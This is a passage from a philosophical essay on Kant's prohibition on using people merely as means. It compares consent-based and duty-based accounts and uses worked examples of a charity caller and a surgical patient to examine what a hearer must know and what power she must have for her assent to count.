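| Korsgaard | Yes | Yes if the action is taking them by force; no on Kleingeld's description | Yes if the action is forcing people; no if it is experimenting on them | No |
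| O'Neill and Hill | Yes | Yes, if the maxim is to take them whatever he says | Yes, if the maxim is to take people whatever they say | Yes |
| Parfit | Usually | No, since one death saves five | Depends on the benefits | No, because there is no use |
| Bare actual consent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kleingeld | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the cases Kleingeld chose, her account gives the answers most people would give. It has more trouble with the unconscious jogger, who cannot give actual consent to CPR. Kleingeld replies that a rescuer who acts from a maxim of helping doesn't use the jogger, because his end is to save her life and his means is the CPR. She blames the problem on two influential translators, H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, who wrote "treat" where Kant wrote "use". Fahmy is not persuaded. The rescuer needs the jogger's body to perform CPR, and Kleingeld says elsewhere that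 using a person's body counts as using the person.

Fahmy also describes a thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car. The thief may never think about the owner, so on Kleingeld's definition he may not be using the owner, even though Kant lists attacks on property as clear examples of using someone. Kleingeld could reply that using people's property is a way of using them. But if using someone's property counts as using that person, it is harder to deny that using the jogger's body does too.

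A rescuer who roams the parks looking for people to resuscitate only to become famous does use the jogger merely as a means, but Kleingeld says that he may still resuscitate her. She compares him to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the normal price purely out of self-interest and so does the right thing for a bad reason. The same distinction applies to speech. A reporter who warns a family about a flood only so that he can film their faces is using them, but he still ought to warn them.

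Kleingeld's position on honest mistakes is less clear. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn returns to the hypnotised cab driver, who seems willing but cannot refuse, and imagines a passenger who would find another cab if the driver objected. Kahn thinks that on Kleingeld's account the passenger still uses the driver merely as a means, because the driver's apparent consent isn't genuine. Kleingeld's definition seems to imply otherwise, since the passenger made the ride conditional on the driver's consent and was only wrong about having it. However, she also says that actual consent is necessary to avoid using someone merely as a means, and by that standard Kahn is right. The definition seems better than this stricter requirement, because a speaker who asks sincerely and takes reasonable care may still misread the answer, which is not the same fault as disregarding it.

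### Justified force

Pallikkathayil's main objection to possible consent is that it forbids every use of force, coercion and deception, since Kant allows no exceptions to the ban on using people merely as means. She thinks this is implausible in itself and conflicts with Kant's political philosophy. Kant allows force in self-defence, in preventing crimes and in punishing criminals. He also lets people force others to leave the state of nature, a condition without shared laws or courts, and join a political community.

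Kahn defends O'Neill and Korsgaard separately. He thinks the objection misunderstands O'Neill and ignores what Korsgaard says about it. O'Neill's test applies only to fundamental maxims. This restriction excused the surprise party, and it would also excuse the officer, whose fundamental maxim need not be one of force. O'Neill also holds that consent depends on background conditions. She writes that a prostitute and a client may appear to agree freely, yet pimping, brothel keeping and social ostracism may make the transaction coerced, even if the client is not doing the coercing. Kahn extends this point to the state, arguing that without laws, courts and some right of self-defence, people would have little power to refuse anything, so some force may be needed to make consent possible.

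This is a good defence of having a police force, but it does less to explain the particular arrest. The burglar has no say in what the officer is doing to him. Arrests in general protect other people's power to refuse, but that doesn't help him. Kahn therefore relies heavily on the claim that force is no part of the officer's fundamental maxim, which is hard to assess without a way of telling which of the officer's intentions are fundamental.

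Korsgaard accepts that the formula of humanity forbids all deception and coercion, but she treats it as an ideal standard for dealings among people of good will. For dealing with people who lack good will, she relies on Kant's formula of universal law, which requires us to act only on maxims that we could will everyone to follow. Pallikkathayil objects in a footnote that this undermines the formula of humanity as a principle of practical reason. Kahn answers that it would do so only if such a principle had to apply in all conditions, and that ideals can be useful without applying in all conditions. Kahn is right that an ideal can guide people who fall short of it. But a speaker also needs to know when he has left the conditions in which the ideal binds him, and he can't work that out just from knowing that it is an ideal.

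Pallikkathayil's own proposal starts from rights. As Kahn reports it, she holds that one person treats another as a mere means if and only if he violates the other person's rights or expresses a denial of that person's equal standing. She also thinks that rights become definite only under a legal system, so on her view we could not settle what counts as using someone without knowing the laws. Kahn replies that people can behave badly within their rights. If a stranger with a badly disfigured face walks into a coffee shop, the other customers have a right to stare, but they ought to look away.

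Kahn later gave up consent readings altogether. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, he points out that for Kant an unmarried couple who have consensual sex use each other merely as means, so neither possible nor actual consent can be enough. Defenders of rational consent can meet this objection by saying that agreeing to such use would be irrational. But Kahn argues that their account is circular. Kant already regards morality as a form of rationality, so we would be explaining which actions are rational by asking what the other person could rationally consent to.

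Kahn also thinks that consent readings began with a mistranslation. The verb in the passage about the lender is *einstimmen*, which he would translate as "align" or "attune". He collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and in most of them "consent" makes little or no sense. In one, pleasure brings nature into line with freedom, and nature can't consent. These passages are evidence that the word is broader than "consent", but they don't show that consent is irrelevant to the lender. Kahn admits that the translation works in some passages, such as one about whether a whole people could agree to a law. The lender is also a person responding to what someone proposes to do, so his case is closer to that one than to the passage about nature.

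Kahn proposes no replacement for the consent test. He thinks we should understand the action in its setting, including the culture and the agent's intentions, and then judge directly whether the agent is using someone merely as a means. As he notes, applying a consent test takes judgment too, but with a test, the person judging at least knows what to look for.

### Duties that consent cannot change

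Fahmy thinks that consent accounts fail because they apply the lesson of one example to every case. She borrows the legal theorist Victor Tadros's distinction between consent-sensitive and consent-insensitive duties. A person who is owed a consent-sensitive duty can release the other person from it by consenting, whereas a consent-insensitive duty remains in force whatever the person owed it says. The duty not to take someone's bicycle is consent-sensitive, because the owner can lend it. Kant's borrower also breaks a consent-sensitive duty, since he may take the lender's money only with the lender's valid consent. It is natural for Kant to mention agreement in that example, but this does not show that agreement is what matters in every case.

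By her own definition, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and in doing so violates a duty, of either kind, that X owes to Y.

Fahmy adapts a proposal from Tadros to work out which duties consent cannot change. If it would be wrong for a woman to do something to herself for a certain purpose, it is wrong for someone else to do it to her for that purpose, even with her consent. For a Kantian, it is wrong to destroy one's own capacity for morality or to deny one's equal standing with others. Fahmy concludes that nobody may kill a willing person merely as a means to some optional goal. She leaves room for some assisted dying, partly because Kant left open the case of a man with rabies who kills himself to avoid harming others.

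Fahmy argues that the duty to respect people is also consent-insensitive. Kant condemns servility, which includes letting others trample on one's rights, and she infers that nobody has the authority to release others from the duty to respect him. Suppose a man makes himself popular by ridiculing a friend's stammer at parties, and the friend says he doesn't mind. On Fahmy's view, the man is using his friend merely as a means even if the friend's consent is valid, but on Kleingeld's view he might not be, provided that he would stop if his friend objected.

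Kleingeld could answer that ridicule is wrong for a different reason, because it fails to treat the friend as an end. Fahmy objects that this reply makes the category of mere means pointless, since the category is supposed to pick out the wrongful ways of using people. The friend has the same complaint whichever label we choose. It is harder to say when consent removes disrespect. Close friends often insult each other, and their consent is part of what makes the insults harmless. Fahmy's distinction needs a test for telling such teasing from contempt that the victim has merely learned to put up with.

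Fahmy has a stronger point about consent to wrongdoing. Kleingeld writes that people should not agree to help in a deception or to become slaves, and that nobody should ask them to. Fahmy replies that these cases differ. If a woman lends her car to a man who needs it for a fraud, she should have refused, but he has not stolen the car. If she agrees to be his slave, her agreement gives him no permission. To tell the two cases apart, we have to know what a person has the authority to permit, and we cannot learn that from whether she agreed. Fahmy makes the same complaint about the dictator case, where Kleingeld condemns the dictator for ignoring consent without asking whether anyone could authorise such experiments.

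The duty-based account easily resolves the cases that caused problems for the other accounts. The passer-by who performs CPR uses the jogger, but in doing so fulfils a duty to her and breaks none. An officer who makes a lawful arrest without excessive force carries out the duties of her office, which do not depend on the suspect's agreement. Someone who looks out of the window to see whether pedestrians are wearing coats breaks no duty to them.

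A drawback of this view is that we must know our duties before we can say whether someone is using another person merely as a means. Fahmy accepts this and draws a comparison with wrongful coercion. A landlord who says "pay the rent or I'll take you to court" and one who says "pay the rent or I'll have you beaten up" are both making threats, and we can't explain the difference without mentioning what a landlord is allowed to do to a tenant. She adds that we can still derive duties from the formula of humanity by starting from its command to treat people as ends.

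This is persuasive about arrests and rescues but incomplete for speech. Fahmy explains the false promise as taking the lender's money without valid consent, but many lies take nothing from the hearer. A man who lies to his sister about where he spent the weekend takes none of her property, so if he wrongs her, it must be because he owed it to her not to deceive her. Such a duty would matter under Fahmy's definition, but the definition doesn't explain why he has it, which Korsgaard's argument about ignorance and power was meant to do.

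### Refusing, agreeing and having reason to agree

The least adequate requirement on a speaker is that the hearer have a good reason to agree. Suppose a fundraiser invents a story to get a miser to give to famine relief. The miser has excellent reasons to give, and on Parfit's reading he could perhaps rationally consent even to the lie. Kleingeld says that the formula of humanity does not allow us to trick an egoist into contributing to a good cause, even if he has a duty to contribute. The fundraiser has weighed the reasons on the miser's behalf without the miser knowing that there was anything to weigh.

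Actual agreement is a more plausible requirement, but it can't apply to every act of speaking. A tourist who stops a woman to ask for directions is already using her attention, and he can't ask permission to speak without speaking. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent always has to be explicit, and she could say that the tourist makes his use of the woman's attention conditional on her consent by being ready to leave if she shakes her head. In that case, he owes her the chance to refuse when he starts speaking. The same applies to unwelcome remarks. A man whose friend tells him that he drinks too much never agreed to hear it, but he knows what his friend is doing and can end the conversation.

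Actual agreement matters once the speaker wants something further, such as the hearer's money or her time on Saturday. Here Kleingeld adds that the speaker must be prepared to let the hearer's answer settle the matter, which Korsgaard's two conditions do not make explicit. For example, a salesman might ask a customer whether she minds his recording the call when the recorder has been running since she picked up the phone. If she says she doesn't mind, he has asked politely and has her consent, but he would have kept recording even if she had objected.

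A nurse who wants her Saturday free can tell her colleague why she is asking him to take her shift and remind him of the favour he owes her. If he still says no, she has to work the shift or ask someone else. She is not entitled to put his name on the rota just because he has every reason to agree.

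## What the hearer must know

Korsgaard's first condition is that the hearer knows "what is going on". She doesn't define the phrase, and even a short conversation has a great deal going on in it. Suppose a man called Peter phones a woman called Joan one evening and asks her to give £40 to a night shelter for homeless people in her town. Joan could be mistaken about several things:

- Whether what Peter tells her is true. He says the shelter turned away nine people last night, and perhaps it turned away none.
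- What kind of speech act he is performing. He may introduce the call as a survey about homelessness when it is an appeal for money.
- His purpose. He may want beds for the shelter, or he may want her name for a list that he plans to sell.
- Who he is. He could be a volunteer, an employee of a call centre or a thief (or, these days, a machine).
- What will follow if she says yes. Her bank may pay £40 once, or £40 every month until she notices.

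Joan can believe something false and still know what Peter is doing. If the shelter has miscounted and Peter repeats its figure in good faith, she is wrong about the number, but she still knows that he is asking for money and telling her why he thinks the shelter needs it. Kant's duty of truthfulness is limited in the same way, because a speaker can only undertake to say what he believes. Mahon (2003), in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*, quotes the scholar Heimo Hofmeister, who thought it absurd to require people always to tell the truth when they cannot always know it.

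The hearer must know what kind of speech act she is hearing to judge how far to rely on it. Dougherty notes in *Deception and Consent* that buyers and sellers may disguise their interests from each other while they bargain, and that people allow sellers some "puffery". If a shopkeeper calls a kettle the best in town, his customer knows it is a sales pitch. If a friend who secretly gets a fee from the shop says the same thing, the customer will take it as advice. In an example of Korsgaard's, a philanthropist pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find people who meet his criteria and give them money. The people he questions may benefit, but she still calls his method "tricky and underhanded". They agreed to answer questions without knowing that he was assessing them.

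How much a speaker's identity matters depends on the exchange. Dougherty points out that a householder who lets in a man disguised as a police officer has not validly consented to his entering, because she meant to admit an officer. But if Peter's real name is Piotr and he uses "Peter" at work, Joan can still agree to everything he is asking of her, though she does need to know which charity will get the money.

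Korsgaard writes that anyone who needs another person's contribution "must put the facts before her". A reasonable minimum is that Joan knows what Peter is trying to get from her and what agreeing would commit her to. He doesn't have to tell her every other fact, but he may not count on her being ignorant of it.

### From a lie to a silence

Suppose first that there is no shelter and Peter intends to keep the £40. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, describe almost the same fraud. A woman tells a man who is anxious about refugees that she is collecting for a refugee children's charity, then keeps the fifty dollars he gives her. They argue that she controls his decision as surely as if she had threatened to post intimate pictures of him online. She knows which fact will settle the matter for him, and she gives him a false version of it. Joan likewise cannot assent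 to what Peter is doing, because she has decided to support a shelter and nobody has asked her to support Peter himself.

Now suppose the shelter exists and will receive her £40, but Peter knows that it turned nobody away last night. Bromwich and Millum hold that deceiving someone about a matter that is hers to decide is always wrong to some degree, because it interferes with her decision. But they think it invalidates her consent only if it conceals a deal breaker, a fact that would have changed her answer, and the deceiver had reason to think it would. If Joan would have given the money anyway, her gift is valid, although Peter has still wronged her. This usefully refines Korsgaard's account by allowing that Joan can assent to the gift even though she had no chance to assent to the way Peter tried to get it.

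Peter can also mislead Joan by telling the truth. He says, "The council cut our grant in March." It did, but in April a foundation replaced the grant with a larger one. He mentions the cut so that Joan will think the shelter is about to close. His plan wouldn't work if she knew about the new grant, so it fails Korsgaard's test just as a lie would, and Joan cannot assent to it. Bromwich and Millum take the same view of a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one. She hasn't lied, but the patient will assume the list is complete.

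Some philosophers think misleading someone with the truth is less bad than lying, because the hearer draws the false conclusion herself. Joan could have asked whether anyone had replaced the grant, and Peter would then have had to lie or admit the truth. The British philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that misleading and lying are morally on a par. Korsgaard's test supports Saul here, since Peter picked that sentence because he expected Joan not to ask.

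The undisclosed commission is a harder case. Everything Peter says is true, but he doesn't mention that he works for an agency that keeps £16 of every £40. Dougherty doesn't count an omission as deception if it merely lets an existing false belief continue. If Joan already assumed that her whole gift would go to the shelter, Peter hasn't deceived her by Dougherty's definition. Korsgaard uses the word more broadly. In a footnote, she says that people who ask us questions usually rely on a context that everyone assumes. She is prepared to call it deception if the questioner knows that the assumption is false and uses it, thinking that we would otherwise refuse to answer.

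The choice of word makes little difference to Joan. She thinks she is giving the shelter £40, but the shelter gets £24 and the agency gets £16. Because she doesn't know the agency is getting anything, she can't decide whether to pay it, so she has not assented to that part of the transaction. The knowledge condition therefore requires more than not causing false beliefs.

It would be different if the shelter received the full £40 and paid Peter an hourly wage from a separate budget. Joan's gift would do what she thinks it does, and she could assent to it without knowing about his wages. But if the agency has found that donations fall when callers mention their pay, and has told callers never to bring it up, it is relying on donors' ignorance, even if every caller would answer honestly when asked.

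Finally, Peter may say nothing about a matter that Joan never raises. A church runs the shelter, and Joan would never knowingly give money to a church. Peter knows who runs it but not that she would mind. Bromwich and Millum discuss a case of Dougherty's in which Candace asks to store antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. In earlier work, Dougherty accepted that Courtney's consent was invalid but excused Candace because her ignorance was justifiable. Bromwich and Millum reply that the consent was valid, because Candace knew no more than Courtney and so could not have used the fact to control her.

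Peter knows more than Candace did, but he has no reason to think that the church matters to Joan, and his request doesn't depend on her not knowing about it. So it seems she can assent. But if she says early in the call that she never gives to churches, and he carries on without saying who runs the shelter, she can't assent, because he is now using her mistake.

### Reticence and lying in Kant

Kant was strict about lies, but he accepted a good deal of silence. Anderson-Gold (2011) observes in *Privacy, Respect and the Virtues of Reticence in Kant* that many readers have inferred from his view of lying that he must be equally strict about telling the truth. In a 1766 letter to the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, Kant admitted that he was convinced of many things he would never have the courage to say, but added, "I shall never say anything I do not believe." In the *Metaphysics of Morals*,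 he writes that "every human being has his secrets and dare not confide blindly in others", partly because others may take advantage of what they learn.

Kant separates reticence, which is keeping one's thoughts to oneself, from lying, which is declaring what one doesn't think. Mahon (2009), in *The Truth About Kant On Lies*, finds three senses of "lie" in Kant's moral philosophy. The ethical sense is the broadest and includes lies to oneself. The sense that belongs to right, or justice, covers all lies to other people, while the "juristic" sense covers only lies that harm particular people. Saying nothing is not a lie in any of these senses. *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006), which draws on Kant's correspondence with a reader of that name, likewise argues that letting someone remain ignorant need not deceive her.

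In his lectures, Kant describes a man who packs his bags so that other people will conclude he is going on a journey. Kant says the man has not lied to them, because they had no right to expect him to declare his plans. If this were Kant's settled view, he would be more lenient than Korsgaard about Peter's remark on the grant. But the lectures are an uncertain guide to his settled view. According to the Kant scholar Jens Timmermann, Kant at first accepted a traditional distinction between lies and morally innocent falsehoods, and rejected it in his later publications. Cambridge University Press's *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025) adds that in the 1770s Kant thought lying was wrong because it broke a tacit social contract, which is not the argument he gives in the *Groundwork*.

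He seems to have applied the strict view to himself. A Prussian journal reported in 1848 that his conscience troubled him in his last years because he had once got out of an unwelcome invitation by pretending to have another. Korsgaard, by contrast, leaves lies that protect the speaker's privacy out of her essay on lying because she is not convinced that they are wrong.

Kant's permission to keep quiet doesn't settle whether Peter may keep quiet about the commission. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, points out that Kant fails to distinguish reticence from keeping a secret. Mahon arranges the options on a scale from candour, through informativeness, reticence and secrecy, to deception and lying. He bases the scale on the British philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to be as informative as the exchange requires. Mahon defines a person as reticent if she doesn't mention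 something that she believes the hearer doesn't know and considers irrelevant to the purposes of the exchange. A woman chatting to a stranger on a plane is reticent about her salary and her tumour. If she hides the same tumour from her son, she may be keeping a secret.

Mahon argues that secrets need a justification, though a weaker one than lies do, whereas most people think secrets generally need none. Peter is reticent about what he had for breakfast, but his commission bears directly on Joan's decision, so he needs a reason for not mentioning it. Hoping that she will give more is a bad reason. Kant also noticed that people who "talk freely, but with prudence" keep secrets better than quiet people, because they always have something else to talk about. A caller who chats happily about the shelter's cook and its three-legged cat may be hiding the commission more effectively than one who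 says little.

The hearer can also know something nobody has told her. Mahon describes two people at a party who talk stiffly about real estate although both know that one of them has just published a critical review of the other's book. He calls this non-acknowledgment. If Joan used to work in a call centre and Peter knows it, they may both be aware that he earns a commission. He can then leave the commission unmentioned without depriving her of information she needs to decide.

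Suppose instead that Joan asks Peter whether he gets a share. He can say that he would rather not discuss it. She will probably suspect the truth because, as Korsgaard notes, people normally answer ordinary questions and a refusal makes others suspicious. But Joan is better off than before because she knows that Peter is withholding something and roughly what it concerns. If she gives the money anyway, she has agreed to do so without that information. An open refusal to answer therefore respects the knowledge condition, unlike a false answer.

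### Shiffrin on what a lie damages

The American legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin explains what is wrong with lying without relying on the idea of assent. Her book *Speech Matters* (2014) starts from the fact that people have no direct access to each other's minds. Joan can guess at Peter's thoughts from his tone of voice, but to know precisely what he believes or intends, she needs him to tell her. Everyone therefore depends on sincere speech, both to learn about the world from other people and to understand them well enough to treat them properly.

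On Shiffrin's view, a liar presents a statement as what he believes when he knows he doesn't believe it. If everyone acted on his principle, people would have no reliable way of knowing one another's minds. Shiffrin recognises that speakers suspend the usual presumption of sincerity in some contexts, such as fiction, where nobody is entitled to take the words as a report of what the speaker thinks. Outside such contexts, a lie corrupts a means of communication that belongs to everyone.

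Shiffrin's account differs from Korsgaard's in several ways, one of which is that it doesn't require a liar to intend to deceive. Suppose Peter's script includes the line "I've visited the shelter myself". Joan has read in the newspaper that none of the callers ever has, and Peter knows she has read it. He says the line anyway, because his supervisor is listening. For Shiffrin, he has lied. On Korsgaard's account, it is hard to see how he wronged Joan, since he wasn't relying on her ignorance and didn't expect to gain anything by the remark.

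Shiffrin also treats lying and misleading as different wrongs. When Peter tells Joan about the grant cut in March, he sincerely reports something he believes, so he hasn't lied. Shiffrin can still criticise him for deceiving Joan, but she needs a further reason. For Korsgaard, the lie and the misleading truth have the same main fault, because both depend on Joan not knowing what Peter is doing.

Shiffrin better explains why an unbelieved or pointless lie might still be wrong, and why Joan's neighbours also have a complaint when Peter makes it harder for them to trust the next caller. But if Peter has taken Joan's £40 for an imaginary shelter, she has a complaint her neighbours don't share, and Korsgaard explains it more directly. The accounts are compatible. Shiffrin herself says, in a passage Mahon quotes, that fraud deprives its victim of the chance to "apprehend and respond in real time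 to the crime against her". In Korsgaard's terms, Joan has the power to put the phone down, but she can't use it against a fraud she doesn't know about.

### Why nobody can disclose everything

Doctors need their patients' consent but cannot tell them everything, so medical ethicists have long debated how much a patient must know. Onora O'Neill's "Some Limits of Informed Consent" (2003) develops her earlier point that people consent to things only under a description. She argues that consent is a propositional attitude, meaning that, like belief, it is an attitude towards a proposition. A proposition describes an event in one way and leaves out other descriptions of it. Joan agrees to give the shelter £40. The shelter spends the money on a boiler part, but she has not consented to buying a boiler part, a description that never crossed her mind. Consent also does not automatically extend to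 the consequences of what a person agrees to. A patient can consent to an operation without consenting to each of its effects, even the inevitable ones.

Peter could not solve this by talking for longer, because however many descriptions he added, there would always be others. O'Neill concludes that complete, wholly specific consent is an illusion. The Canadian philosopher Mark Kingwell, whom Mahon quotes in his 2003 article, makes a related point about speakers. He asks whether telling the whole truth would mean saying everything he knew, everything he could remember or everything relevant. He suspects that people always follow guidelines specific to the situation, usually about relevance.

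O'Neill proposes that consent procedures should protect people from deception and coercion, let them control how much information they receive, and allow them to change their minds. Peter could easily do this by describing the gift briefly, answering whatever Joan asks and telling her how to cancel. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's criticism of the usual view that consent procedures exist because autonomous choices are worthy of respect in themselves. But it argues that she cannot derive the wrongness of coercion from the principle she puts in its place, and that we should think instead about respecting persons as ends. This objection is to her justification for asking for consent, which her argument about descriptions doesn't depend on.

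The argument about descriptions raises a difficulty for Korsgaard. If a hearer always agrees under some description, we need to know which description has to be accurate. The description Peter is acting on is an obvious candidate. Requiring it to be accurate rules out the thief's call, because the thief's own description of the call would mention keeping the money. But it doesn't rule out the conduct of the doctor who leaves out a side effect because she has forgotten it or finds it tedious to explain, since the side effect is no part of her purpose. Joan must therefore know at least what she is committing herself to as well as what Peter is after.

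In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and O'Neill take the argument further by treating informing as an act that one person performs with another, and that can fail. They criticise a common picture of information as something that flows from one person to another, so that a doctor has informed a patient once she has passed enough of it along. In their view, the speaker must be truthful and take care to be accurate, and must also say something that this particular hearer can follow and that bears on her decision. If Peter reads out two pages of terms at top speed, Joan has received the information according to the common picture, but he has not informed her of anything.

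A company can do the same thing in print. Mahon recalls that Jonathan Weil, the reporter who first scrutinised the accounts of the American energy company Enron, worked from documents that Enron itself had published. The relevant facts were available to any investor who could find them among all the others and see what they meant.

Bromwich and Millum distinguish the disclosure requirement, which concerns what the person asking for consent must tell the other person, from the understanding requirement, which concerns what the other person must grasp. Either can be met without the other. Joan may already understand direct debits without Peter's help, or he may explain them clearly while she is distracted by a pan boiling over.

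Korsgaard's phrase "knowledge of what is going on" describes the hearer's state of mind, so it seems to require understanding. Suppose the line crackles as Peter says "every month", and Joan hears only "forty pounds" and says yes. She has not agreed to a monthly payment. But Peter has not used her, since he told her the truth and had no reason to think she had missed it. If he notices that she sounds vague and still hurries on to her bank details, he is taking advantage of the crackle. Bromwich and Millum say that someone who asks a friend a favour just as a loud train goes past should ask again rather than rely on a polite nod.

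Dougherty distinguishes two approaches to a theory of valid consent. A duty-first approach starts from what the speaker owes the hearer, and her consent is invalid if he fails to provide it. An awareness-first approach starts from what the hearer must be aware of. This second approach has the odd result that the validity of her consent doesn't depend on whether a deceiver caused her mistake or she made it herself.

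Bromwich and Millum raise a practical objection to Dougherty's earlier version, on which consent is invalid whenever the person doesn't know a fact they would have objected to. Two people about to have sex after a successful first date can be fairly sure that some such fact exists. One of them might be put off by how the other voted, or by his watching *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. If people must take reasonable steps to ensure that consent is valid, these two would have to question each other for at least an hour. Peter would likewise have to tell Joan about the shelter's religion, its politics and its director's divorce.

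The sensible position uses both ideas. Whether Joan has assented to a proposal depends on whether she understood it. She has not assented if the crackling line kept her from understanding it, but the failure to mention the church does not invalidate her assent. Whether Peter has wronged her depends on what he told her, what he had reason to think she wanted to know and whether he ignored signs that she hadn't followed.

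### Can deception leave autonomy intact?

Korsgaard says that lies violate the hearer's autonomy. In a 2005 article on manipulation and respect, the American philosopher Sarah Buss disputes the assumption that deception prevents people from governing themselves. People always act with incomplete and partly false beliefs, and we don't usually say that they have stopped governing themselves. When Joan gave £40 to an imaginary shelter, she considered the request, remembered what she could afford and made up her mind. Peter did not damage her ability to reason. Her neighbour gave £40 to a real shelter after an honest call, when neither she nor the caller knew that the treasurer was about to run off with the money. Both women wrongly believed that they were helping homeless people. If the neighbour directed her own action, it is hard to see why Joan didn't.

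Mahon takes the opposite view in his 2024 article on deception and coercion, arguing that deception always violates autonomy, and more completely than threats do. A bank teller with a gun to her head knows she is carrying out the robber's will and may look for a chance to resist. Someone who gives a con artist money for a new church roof doesn't know there is anything to resist. Mahon quotes the philosopher Jovan Babić, who says the victim becomes "a pure instrument of somebody else's will". This explains why deception is so effective, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Joan's neighbour didn't know there was anything to resist either.

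A better reply is to concede that Joan's powers of self-government were working normally, and to argue that the liar violated her authority to direct her own life. "Autonomy" can mean either this authority or the ability to direct one's life, and someone can override the authority without harming the ability. The thief in Korsgaard's voting example doesn't make his victim any worse at judging candidates. Peter, too, took over a decision that belonged to Joan, by choosing her beliefs so that she would reach the answer he wanted. Nobody took over her neighbour's decision until the treasurer stole the money, and he did so without deceiving the neighbour into giving. This reply fits Bromwich and Millum's explanation, in which the fault is one person's illegitimate control over another's decision. Kantians should therefore be careful with the word "autonomy", since a lie can violate someone's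 autonomy without making her less able to direct her life.

Advance consent is a harder problem. Mahon, in *Kant and the perfect duty to others not to lie*, concludes that Kant's argument fails to rule out lies told to people who have agreed to hear them without knowing which statements will be lies. Suppose Joan helps a charity train its callers by agreeing to receive several appeals with invented stories over the next month. These will be mixed in with her usual real calls, and nobody will tell her which are which. Peter calls with one of the invented stories, and she believes all of it.

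In his 2024 article, Mahon denies that anyone can agree to be deceived even in general, because the agreement would remove the trust that deception needs. But Joan's case seems possible. Most of her calls are still genuine, so she has reason to keep believing callers, and one will occasionally fool her. A defender of Korsgaard could say that Joan, like the patient who authorised her doctor's lies, agreed only to a policy and had no chance to accept or refuse this particular lie. That is true, yet she would have no complaint against Peter when she learned what he had done.

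The best way to deal with this is to ask what Joan knows and can do about the scheme as a whole, rather than about each call. She knows that some of the calls are false, she knows why, and she can drop out whenever she likes. Peter's plan works even though she knows all this. It requires only that she not know which calls are false, and she has agreed to that. The agreement protects him only while he keeps to its terms. If he takes her card number at the end of a call and charges her £40, she can fairly object that she agreed only to listen to made-up stories, not to pay for them.

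## What power the hearer must have

Joan could drop out of the training scheme at any time and hang up on any caller. Many hearers have less control. Korsgaard's second condition requires only "some power over the proceedings", and a hearer can have power over one part of an exchange but none over another.

Suppose a woman called Ruth has gallstones, and her surgeon thinks he should remove her gallbladder. They meet in his consulting room to talk about it. In an ordinary consultation, Ruth has at least five powers:

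- She can leave, or end the conversation.
- She can refuse the operation.
- She can ask questions and raise objections.
- She can make herself heard, so that the surgeon recognises an objection as an objection and takes it into account.
- She can change the subject or the terms, for example by asking whether she could wait six months.

Taking these powers away one at a time helps to show which of them she needs in order to assent.

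### Leaving and refusing

A hearer doesn't always need to be able to leave, but a speaker must not rely on her being unable to. Suppose Ruth is in a hospital bed with a drip in her arm when the surgeon comes round. She can still say no, or ask him to come back after lunch, so her agreement to the operation counts as much as it would in his consulting room. It would be different if she had walked out of two earlier appointments and he had waited until she was on the drip so that he could wear her down.

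Suppose the surgeon answers Ruth's questions for an hour but will operate on Thursday whatever she says. She may be glad about the operation, but she can't assent to it, because her answer has no effect on whether it happens. In every version of the case, she needs the power to prevent the operation by refusing.

More often a hearer can refuse, but only at a cost, like the tenant whose landlord could take away her flat. Korsgaard's wording left that case open. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, suggests that the size of the cost isn't what matters. Under his "Subjective Principle", a person's consent is invalid if

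1. she believes, or thinks there is some chance, that she would suffer a penalty for refusing,
2. the penalty would be illegitimate, meaning that it would wrong her, and
3. this belief causes her to consent.

If Ruth's gallbladder is badly infected, refusing the operation might kill her, but she can still consent freely because nobody is imposing the infection on her as a penalty. If the surgeon threatens to withhold her painkillers for one night unless she signs the form, she has much less to lose, yet her consent is invalid. Some penalties are legitimate. In Dougherty's example, a coach threatens to drop a player who refuses a steroids test, and the player's consent to the test is still valid. The tenant's case therefore depends on what the landlord wants, since he may be entitled to evict her for refusing to pay the rent but not for refusing to go to dinner with him.

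This answer is better than a limit on burdens would be, but it requires an account of which penalties are legitimate, and Dougherty does not give one.

The principle also covers remarks that may not be real threats. Dougherty observes that people often keep their threats vague so that they can deny them later or so that the victim will play safe. The surgeon might say, "I'd hate you to lose your place with us." Dougherty also points out that an unloaded gun coerces as effectively as a loaded one. Likewise, if Ruth signs because she fears the surgeon will strike her off his list, her consent is invalid even if he would never have done so.

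More controversially, the principle applies even if the surgeon meant nothing by the remark and doesn't know that Ruth is afraid. Dougherty admits that this is hard on people who act in good faith. But Ruth can fail to agree freely without the surgeon using her, just as Joan failed to agree to a monthly payment when the line crackled. The surgeon would be using Ruth if he noticed her fear and took advantage of it.

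### Questioning and objecting

Suppose next that Ruth can refuse the operation but can't ask about it or object to anything the surgeon says. He describes the procedure in two minutes, holds out a form and says, "Yes or no?" If Ruth is a theatre nurse who has seen the operation a hundred times, her consent may be valid. Most patients would need to ask questions to find out what they were agreeing to, so if they couldn't ask, they would fail the knowledge condition.

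The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gives a further reason for letting hearers ask questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he holds that people who speak in order to reach an understanding implicitly guarantee that they could give good reasons for what they say. The hearer is free to answer yes or no. When the surgeon tells Ruth that she ought to have the operation, he is claiming that what he says is true, that it is appropriate for him to say it, and that he means it. Ruth can challenge any of these claims. She can ask whether the stones will really cause more trouble, whether he is the right person to advise her, or whether he is just trying to fill a gap in his schedule. (One critic replies that people also reject remarks for their volume or style, so the list may be incomplete.)

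Habermas calls this kind of dealing communicative action. Its participants seek an agreement that each of them can challenge, and they succeed only if they freely agree that what they plan to do is reasonable. In strategic action, a speaker tries to produce an effect that serves his own goal. An older entry in the same encyclopedia, also titled *Jürgen Habermas*, explains that the speaker appeals to the hearer's desires and fears, and that she cooperates because of what she will get out of it. The surgeon acts strategically if he mentions that Friday's patients get private rooms in order to fill a gap in his Friday schedule.

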